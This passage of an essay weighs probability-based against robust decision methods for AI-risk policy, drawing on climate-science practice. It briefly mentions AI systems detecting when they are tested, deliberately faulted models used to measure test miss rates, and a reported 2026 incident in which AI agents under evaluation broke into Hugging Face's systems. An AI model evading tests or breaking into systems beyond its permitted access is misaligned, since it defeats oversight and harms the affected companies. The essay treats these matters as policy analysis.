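If *L* is 10,000, light rules would have to be very safe to be worth choosing. In 2022, the median estimate of the chance of extinction was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. At that value of *L*, both groups would prefer staged rules to light ones, so the choice doesn't depend on which estimate is right.

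If a halt is also an option, their disagreement leads them to different policies. At 0.38%, staged rules still have the lowest expected loss, whereas at 3% their expected loss is about 130, compared with 30 for a halt. But if the loss from a halt were 300 instead of 30, the break-even probability between staged rules and a halt would rise from 0.5% to about 7%, and both groups would choose staged rules again. People who seem to disagree about the probability of catastrophe may therefore need to spend more time on how large the loss from a halt would be.

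When two estimates fall on either side of a break-even point, the disagreement isn't always important. In the original example, light rules are slightly better at 13% and staged rules are slightly better at 16%, but the difference in expected loss is about 1 in each case, so a government that picks the wrong policy loses little on average. If the chance is actually 40%, the difference is 18, and a government that chose light rules because it believed the chance was 13% would make a serious mistake.

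For extreme catastrophes, the calculation is very sensitive to small probabilities. If *L* is 100,000, the choice between light and staged rules depends on whether the chance of danger is above or below about 1 in 6,000, and no existing evidence could settle that. A 2024 review by Lempert and colleagues of how the IPCC handles uncertainty cites a similar argument about climate change by the economist Martin Weitzman. He argued that extreme outcomes would dominate any cost-benefit calculation, and that nobody could measure their probability until it was too late to prevent them.

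### Starting with the policy

Robert Lempert and others at RAND developed *robust decision making* for problems like this. In their 2004 essay, Lempert and colleagues call the usual approach "predict-then-act", because analysts first estimate the probabilities and then look for the best policy. Their alternative starts with a policy, asks which conditions would make it fail, and brings in probabilities last. Applied to the invented example, it could go like this:

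1. The analysts list the policies that the government could adopt, and begin with staged rules.
2. They use a computer to test each policy in thousands of plausible futures. These differ in how dangerous AI is, how fast it improves and how often safety tests miss a dangerous system.
3. They separate the futures in which staged rules work well from those in which they work badly, and look for what the bad ones have in common. Suppose staged rules lose 20 if AI is dangerous and the tests catch it, but 100 if the tests miss it. (The original figure of 40 is the average if the tests miss one dangerous system in four.) The policy fails when AI is dangerous and the tests miss it.
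4. They look for a cheap way to reduce this weakness. A second, independent testing team would add 2 to the loss in every future, but the two teams together would miss fewer dangerous systems.
5. They test the revised policy in the same way. When they can't improve it further, they ask how likely the remaining failures would have to be for another policy to be better.

With the second team, staged rules lose 12 if AI is benign, 22 if it is dangerous and the tests catch it, and 102 if it is dangerous and the tests miss it. If the tests miss a share *m* of dangerous systems, the expected loss when AI is dangerous is 22 + 80*m*, which is less than the 30 lost in a halt as long as *m* is below 10%.

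Staged rules would then beat a halt whether AI was benign or dangerous, so the government would need to know whether the tests missed more than one dangerous system in ten, rather than whether *p* was above or below 2/3. Researchers can at least study the miss rate, for example by deliberately training models with hidden faults and counting how many the testers find.

A better policy can remove one dispute about probability but leave another almost unchanged. The choice between staged and light rules still depends on *p*, the chance of danger. If the tests miss 5% of dangerous systems, light rules have the lower expected loss when *p* is below about 14%.

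Both approaches can use the same computer runs. Wigley and Raper reported how often each amount of warming occurred in their runs, as an analyst would to predict outcomes before choosing a policy. Lempert and colleagues would sort the runs by whether a policy succeeded or failed. They describe a climate policy study that identified two main uncertainties, the chance of severe damage and the chance of highly variable weather. Its results show how likely each would have to be before a government should switch from the proposed strategy to another. The other uncertainties in the study had little effect on the near-term choice.

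Officials have used these methods for real decisions. According to the 2024 review, the US Bureau of Reclamation and seven states used robust decision making to find ways to make the Colorado River Basin's water supplies less vulnerable. Flood managers in New Zealand and the Netherlands use a related method called *adaptive pathways*. They identify the point at which a plan stops working, such as 30 centimetres of sea-level rise for a coastal defence, and use scenarios to see how soon it might come. The IPCC's 2021 report helped such planners by showing the range of dates by which the sea might reach a given height, as well as the range of heights at a given date.

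A plan for AI could have a similar tipping point. For example, staged rules might stop working once AI systems can reliably tell when someone is testing them. The government could agree on its next step in advance, as companies do when they set capability thresholds. The climate examples show that officials find this approach usable, but they don't show that the resulting decisions were better than ones based on probabilities would have been.

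Another advantage is that people can agree on an action while disagreeing about the facts behind it. One minister may put the danger from AI at 20% and another at 50%, but both could support the second testing team. If the tests then miss only 5% of dangerous systems, the expected loss of staged rules falls at either figure.

### Whether robust methods hide probabilities

Critics suspect that this method relies on probabilities without stating them. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) examines the method's usual advice, *robust satisficing*, which is to choose a policy that does well enough across a wide range of futures. The paper raises the worry that this advice may seem sensible only because people implicitly assume the actual future will probably fall within that range. It also questions why anyone should settle for "well enough" when a better option may be available.

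The worry is justified when analysts judge a policy by counting the scenarios in which it does well. If light rules do well in 700 of 1,000 futures and analysts call them "70% robust", the analysts have given every future equal weight, as Wigley and Raper did with the IPCC's scenarios.

Sorting the futures avoids much of this problem. The finding that staged rules do worse than a halt when the tests miss a dangerous system doesn't depend on whether 10 or 400 of the runs include such a miss, as long as some do. If the analysts assume that the tests always work, staged rules will look much safer than they are.

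Lempert and colleagues concede in the 2004 essay that their method is subjective. Analysts choose the models and the range of values to test, and their sense of what is politically possible affects which policies they consider. They say it is in many respects even more subjective than predict-then-act, because decision-makers have to choose which futures to remain vulnerable to.

They argue that the method changes what critics look for. Analysts who have to supply probabilities may feel pressure to understate the uncertainty. When the aim is to find a policy's weaknesses, a reviewer can look for plausible models or futures that the analysts left out and that would make the policy fail. For example, a critic of the staged rules could point out that a company might secretly train a system without submitting it for testing, and the analysts could add this to their runs.

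This is a good answer to the charge that the analysts' choices are arbitrary, but the decision still depends partly on likelihood. Someone has to judge which futures are plausible enough to test, as ScenarioMIP's researchers did when they dropped SSP5-8.5. The final choice may also need probabilities. According to the 2024 review, analysts who use them generally add them only when decision-makers are ready to choose between the remaining options. The method therefore reduces the number of probabilities a government needs, and often replaces a vague one, such as the chance that AI is dangerous, with one researchers can investigate.

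### How each format can mislead planners

People who receive a probability may plan only for the most likely case. If AI has a 30% chance of being dangerous, the most likely case is that it is benign, and light rules are best in that case. But light rules have an expected loss of 30, compared with 19 for staged rules. Even an accurate estimate can lead to a poor decision if the planner uses it only to decide which case to ignore. In the 2024 review, critics of the IPCC make a related complaint that its risk assessments focus too much on average estimates and too little on extremes.

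A report can guard against this by giving the break-even probability next to the estimate. "The chance is 30%, and staged rules are worthwhile above 14%" is much harder to misread than "AI will probably be benign".

Scenarios without probabilities can lead to the opposite mistake, choosing a policy by the worst case anyone can imagine. The government in the example would choose a halt if it wanted the smallest worst loss. Suppose a new scenario is then added in which a rival country overtakes it during the halt and releases a dangerous system, with losses of 50 under light rules, 60 under staged rules and 150 under a halt. Staged rules now have the smallest worst loss. If another scenario is added in which a leak from a testing laboratory costs 200 under staged rules and little under the other two policies, light rules have the smallest worst loss. The government has moved from the strictest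 policy to the most permissive because of two scenarios, and nobody has assessed how likely either one is.

In a discussion of the forum post *Model based policy analysis under deep uncertainty*, one supporter of robust methods agrees that focusing on "hyper-unrealistic worst cases" would be counterproductive, and points to research on how to select relevant scenarios. Lempert and colleagues use extreme scenarios mainly to find weaknesses that a government could repair. The story about the laboratory might lead officials to improve its security, even if they think a leak unlikely. If better security costs 1 and would prevent the whole loss of 200, it is worth buying whenever the chance of a leak is above 0.5%.

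## Futures that depend on choices, and how far the climate comparison holds

Whether AI causes a catastrophe depends partly on what governments and companies do, and they may act differently once they have read an estimate of how likely it is. Some people conclude that nobody can give odds for such a future. They might mean any of three claims, which need separate answers: that choices are unpredictable, that a published forecast changes behaviour, or that decision-makers should not assign odds to their own acts.

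### Unpredictable choices

In 2001, Grübler and Nakicenovic rejected putting odds on emissions, arguing partly that nobody can predict human choices. That argument can now be tested against actual emissions. Jiang, Shi and Raftery (2025), in *Mitigation efforts to reduce carbon dioxide emissions and meet the Paris Agreement*, compared what happened from 2015 to 2024 with a statistical forecast based on data up to 2015. The median forecast was a 5.3% rise in the world's carbon dioxide emissions, and the actual rise was 5.6%.

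The forecast was so close partly because two errors cancelled out. Emissions per dollar of output fell by 25% instead of the expected 20%, but the world economy grew by 41%, compared with the growth of about 32% that the median forecasts together implied. The errors for individual countries were larger. US emissions fell by 10%, compared with a median forecast of a 2% rise, and German emissions fell by 28%, compared with a median forecast of a 2% fall.

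World emissions result from decisions in almost two hundred countries, so surprises in one can offset surprises in another. AI forecasters can't count on this, because a few companies and governments make most of the important decisions about AI. This is a good reason to give wide ranges, or odds close to even on what a single government will do, but forecasters can still give probabilities.

### Forecasts that change behaviour

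In 1965 Gordon Moore observed that the number of components on a computer chip was doubling at a regular rate. The industry began to plan around "Moore's Law", and Moore later called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Sarma and colleagues use this example to argue that AI forecasts can also affect what they predict, for instance by attracting investment. A warning can instead help to prevent what it predicts.

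Suppose a catastrophe has a 1% chance under strong policy and a 9% chance under weak policy. Analysts consider the two policies equally likely and publish an overall chance of 5%. The figure alarms voters, and the chance of strong policy rises to 80%.

| Chance of strong policy | Calculation | Overall chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, before the warning | 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 9% | 5% |
| 80%, after the warning | 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 9% | 2.6% |

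The published total is now out of date, but the conditional figures of 1% and 9% haven't changed. Publishing them also lets readers see why a total has changed. If researchers had instead found that weak policy carried only a 4% risk, the total at even odds would have fallen to 2.5%. Someone who saw only the totals couldn't tell whether governments had acted or the danger had been smaller all along. People disputed much the same question after RCP8.5 was retired.

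Analysts can try to allow for the effect of their own forecast. Suppose publishing a figure of 0% would reassure people and reduce the chance of strong policy to 30%, and each percentage point above that would add ten points to the chance. Publishing 5% then leads to a risk of 2.6%, as in the table. Publishing 3.7% leads to a 67% chance of strong policy and a risk of 3.7%, so the forecast is still correct after people respond to it.

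Sometimes any overall risk figure that analysts publish will be wrong, because the government responds to it. Suppose the risk is 1% under strong policy and 9% under weak policy, and the government adopts strong policy only if the published figure is at least 4%. Publishing 4% or more then leads to a risk of 1%, and publishing a lower figure leads to a risk of 9%. The analysts can still publish the risk under each policy.

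Published scenarios can change behaviour even without probabilities. In many of the climate scenarios that meet the Paris targets, new technologies remove large amounts of carbon dioxide from the air. The chapter *Scenarios* reports that these technologies appear so often that they have come to seem inescapable, although they don't exist at the necessary scale. Critics say this has encouraged governments to believe that gradual emissions cuts will be enough.

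Conditional figures have weaknesses too. The 9% stays the same only if the warning affects nothing except the choice of policy. If companies respond by rushing to release their systems before new rules arrive, the risk under weak policy could rise.

A conditional probability can also give a false impression of what a policy achieves. Suppose AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control, and strong policy halves the risk in both cases, from 16% to 8% if it is hard and from 2% to 1% if it is easy. Governments see frightening incidents when AI is hard to control, so they adopt strong policy 90% of the time in that case and only 10% of the time in the other. The chance of catastrophe is then

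- given strong policy: 0.9 × 8% + 0.1 × 1% = 7.3%
- given weak policy: 0.1 × 16% + 0.9 × 2% = 3.4%

Strong policy looks more than twice as dangerous, although it halves the risk in every case. Forecasters should therefore estimate what would happen if a government adopted a policy for reasons unrelated to the danger.

Nobody can score both halves of such a forecast in the real world, because only one policy takes effect. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), a test of AI forecasters, gets around this by running a simulated world with and without an imposed change, such as a country becoming a republic. In a pilot with Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, forecasts became much worse when the added condition changed the simulated world but not when it changed nothing, so the conditional wording wasn't the problem. This is only one pilot, but it suggests that a good record on ordinary questions may not carry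 over to questions about a policy's effects.

### Odds on one's own decision

Some philosophers hold that people should not assign probabilities to their own acts while deciding whether to do them. The example shows why. Suppose a minister choosing between the two policies is 90% sure of choosing the strong one. The overall risk is then 1.8%. If the ministry pays for strong policy only when the risk is above 2%, the minister will decide it isn't needed and choose weak policy, which raises the risk to 9%. The 1.8% was low only because it assumed the minister would probably choose strong policy.

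The minister should instead compare 1% with 9% and ask whether the difference is worth the cost. An overall probability doesn't help with this choice, but other people may still need one. An insurer has no say in the policy, so it has to estimate what the minister will do, just as a port authority has to estimate other countries' emissions.

Most governments are in both positions, because a country can choose its own AI rules but not those of its rivals. If a country's strong policy would leave a 1% risk when a rival also has strict rules and a 6% risk when it doesn't, and the rival is equally likely to do either, the average risk under that policy is 3.5%. The government can calculate this average for each of its options and compare them without estimating how likely it is to choose each one.

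### How climate scientists separate policy from warming

Climate scientists already publish figures in this form. They give a probability range for the warming that would follow from each emission path that climate models will run for the IPCC's next assessment, but they don't assign probabilities to the paths themselves. Hausfather calculated these ranges by running each path through 841 versions of a simple climate model, chosen to fit past warming and the IPCC's assessment of climate sensitivity.

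| Emission path | Carbon dioxide emissions in 2100, billion tonnes a year | Warming in 2100, middle estimate | 5–95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| High: governments roll back climate policy | 55 | 3.3°C | 2.6–4.4°C |
| Medium: policies stay as they were in 2025 | 34 | 2.9°C | 2.2–3.9°C |
| Low: governments aim to stay below 2°C | −9 | 1.8°C | 1.3–2.7°C |

The table gives no overall chance of 3°C, because that would require odds for the paths as well.

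### Putting odds on emissions as well

Several groups have tried to estimate those odds, and Van Vuuren and colleagues cite three of them when explaining why they assign no probabilities to their own scenarios. The three differ mainly in how they treat policy.

Peiran Liu and Adrian Raftery used past trends to forecast each country's population, output per person and emissions per dollar of output, then multiplied the three to get its emissions. Policy enters only through its past effect on those trends, so the method implicitly assumes that governments will keep changing policy much as they have before. In 2021 they put the chance of staying below 2°C on current trends at 5%, as Raftery recounts in *Limiting warming to 2 C requires emissions reductions 80% above Paris Agreement*. They put it at 26% if every country met its first pledge under the Paris Agreement and kept cutting emissions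 at the same rate after 2030.

Jiang and colleagues updated both kinds of estimate with data up to 2024.

| What countries do | Chance of staying below 2°C |
|---|---|
| Continue on current trends | 17% |
| Meet their first pledges, then return to current trends | 20% |
| Meet their first pledges and keep cutting at the same rate | 34% |
| The same, except that the United States returns to its current trend | 27% |

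The rise from 5% to 17% on current trends came from a change in method rather than a better outlook. Jiang and colleagues had changed how they convert emissions into warming, among other things. When they applied the new method to data up to 2015, they got 18%, so nine years of new data lowered the estimate by one percentage point. Even the physical part of a climate forecast can therefore depend heavily on the method.

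Rennert, Errickson and colleagues (2022), in *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2*, combined statistics with the judgments of experts who considered possible changes in policy and technology, so their probabilities account for policy changes. Their median path has emissions falling to about 17 billion tonnes in 2100, with a 5–95% range of −7 to 62 billion. Jiang and colleagues' equivalent range is only 7 to 25 billion.

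This difference changes the odds of the new scenarios. On Jiang and colleagues' figures, emissions in 2100 have less than a 5% chance of being as high as in the Medium scenario. On Rennert and colleagues' figures, even the High scenario's emissions are within the range. The disagreement supports Van Vuuren and colleagues' complaint that such odds depend on judgments researchers don't widely share.

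Rennert and colleagues needed probabilities for future emissions to estimate the average damage from one more tonne of carbon dioxide. They estimated $185, when the US government was using $51. An older model had put it at $44, and most of the increase from that figure came from giving more weight to the distant future, which raised the estimate from $80 to $185. New emission probabilities, a new climate model and a new discounting method had together added $15. People who dispute the probabilities may therefore be arguing about something that affects the result less than how much they value future generations.

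*Determinants of emissions pathways in the coupled climate-social system*, by Moore, Lacasse and colleagues, models climate policy as a result of public opinion, political institutions and the cost of technology. Almost all other climate models take policy as an outside input. In one of the model's feedback loops, described in Carbon Brief's *How to model society's response to climate change*, emissions change the weather, people's experience of the weather can change their views on climate change, and those views affect support for policy. The team simulated 100,000 futures, which fell into five groups with warming in 2100 of between 1.8°C and 3.6°C.

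A model like this shows that forecasters can include people's reactions instead of giving up because of them. But the share of runs in each group is only as good a probability as the assumptions behind it, and the team could use observations to narrow down only some of those assumptions.

### What AI has in place of a climate model

Climate scientists can give a range of warming for each emission path because warming rises roughly in proportion to the total carbon dioxide emitted. No comparable relationship links an AI policy, or an amount of computing power, to the chance of losing control of AI. Researchers have found regular relationships between computing power and how well models perform, but performance doesn't measure harm. A conditional figure for AI, such as a 9% chance of losing control under weak policy, is therefore still a subjective probability.

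Climate science also compares less favourably on damage than on warming. Climate scientists have a physical model of warming, but they have to add much weaker models to estimate the harm it does. Rennert and colleagues' 5–95% range for the effect of one more tonne of carbon dioxide on farming runs from a gain of $23 to a loss of $263.

AI researchers might supply the missing link in pieces. Sienicki and Sienicki suggest estimating narrower conditional probabilities, such as the chance that essential services survive or recover after a specified disruption caused by AI. Researchers could study how quickly institutions respond, or how often people detect dangerous behaviour in time. Estimating the chance of extinction would still require assumptions about steps that nobody has observed.

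Most existing conditional forecasts for AI are based on how the technology develops. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. A government can't choose the speed of progress directly, so it also needs to know how the risk would change under, say, compulsory safety tests.

Climate scientists can also check every year which path the world is on, because countries' emissions are measurable and cause the warming. The best candidate for a similar measure of AI progress is probably the length or complexity of the tasks AI can complete. *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports the panel's finding that this length or complexity doubles every four to seven months. That range is wide, with growth of about three times a year at one end and eight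 times at the other. The measure also doesn't show how well people control AI.

Tests of AI also stop being informative once most models pass them, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide is the same in every year. Sarma and colleagues give the example of the knowledge test MMLU. GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86% in 2023, after which the leading models' scores were too close for the test to separate them. Companies also keep much of the most useful data to themselves, including data on how much AI speeds up their own research.

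There is no agreed unit of harm from AI either. The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) notes that one database already lists 1,600 AI risks in seven domains. Even a single risk, such as loss of control, can have several definitions. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a press release from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, defines it as people being unable to "reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous system. The *International AI Safety Report* counts only cases where regaining control is very costly or impossible. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident arguably met the first definition while it lasted, but it did not meet the second, because people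 stopped it. Forecasters using the two definitions could give very different odds for 2030 and both be right.

Finally, AI leaves less time than climate change does to revise scenarios. Climate modellers can replace theirs every six or seven years because the world warms slowly and the paths barely differ in the first few years. At the rate the UN panel found, the tasks that AI can complete would double between 10 and 18 times in six years. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reports the panel's warning that governments may not get clear evidence until it is too late to use it. *AI 2027*'s forecasters have moved their dates later and then earlier in less than two years.

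### An IPCC for AI

Many people nevertheless want an IPCC for AI. The Ethics Centre calls for a panel modelled on the IPCC that would be independent of companies and of any single government, and would report perhaps every six months. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, argues that AI researchers have ways to produce and summarise evidence but none to form a consensus about it. He wants NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, to fill this gap with pilot projects that draw on the IPCC's experience.

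Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, say that involving governments closely, as the IPCC does, makes them more likely to accept the findings. But they point out that AI's effects are harder to measure and predict than climate change, that companies own much of the best data, and that the IPCC works slowly. They recommend two reports. Governments would help write a broad one over several years, while independent scientists would publish a narrower one every year on the risks from advanced AI.

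Sarma and colleagues think even a yearly report may be too slow if AI becomes capable of transforming society in the late 2020s, and they want analysts to follow several indicators in real time. The UN panel, which has 40 independent experts and must report annually, showed that it can move faster when necessary by publishing its assessment of the Hugging Face incident in September 2026, within months of the break-in. In the assessment, the panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also does not treat the uncertainty as a sign that AI will remain controllable.

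Pouget and colleagues warn that political interests are especially likely to weaken a report when it assigns likelihoods to future scenarios. The warning applies most strongly to odds on what governments will do. For example, Jiang and colleagues give the United States, India and Japan each a 0% chance of meeting their second round of climate pledges. Those governments would be unlikely to approve that estimate in an IPCC summary.

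Conditional figures should be easier for governments to accept, since a country can agree that a policy would reduce a risk without admitting that it probably won't adopt the policy. Pouget and colleagues propose two reports. The one written with governments could therefore give the risk under each policy, and the independent one could add the odds that governments will adopt each policy.
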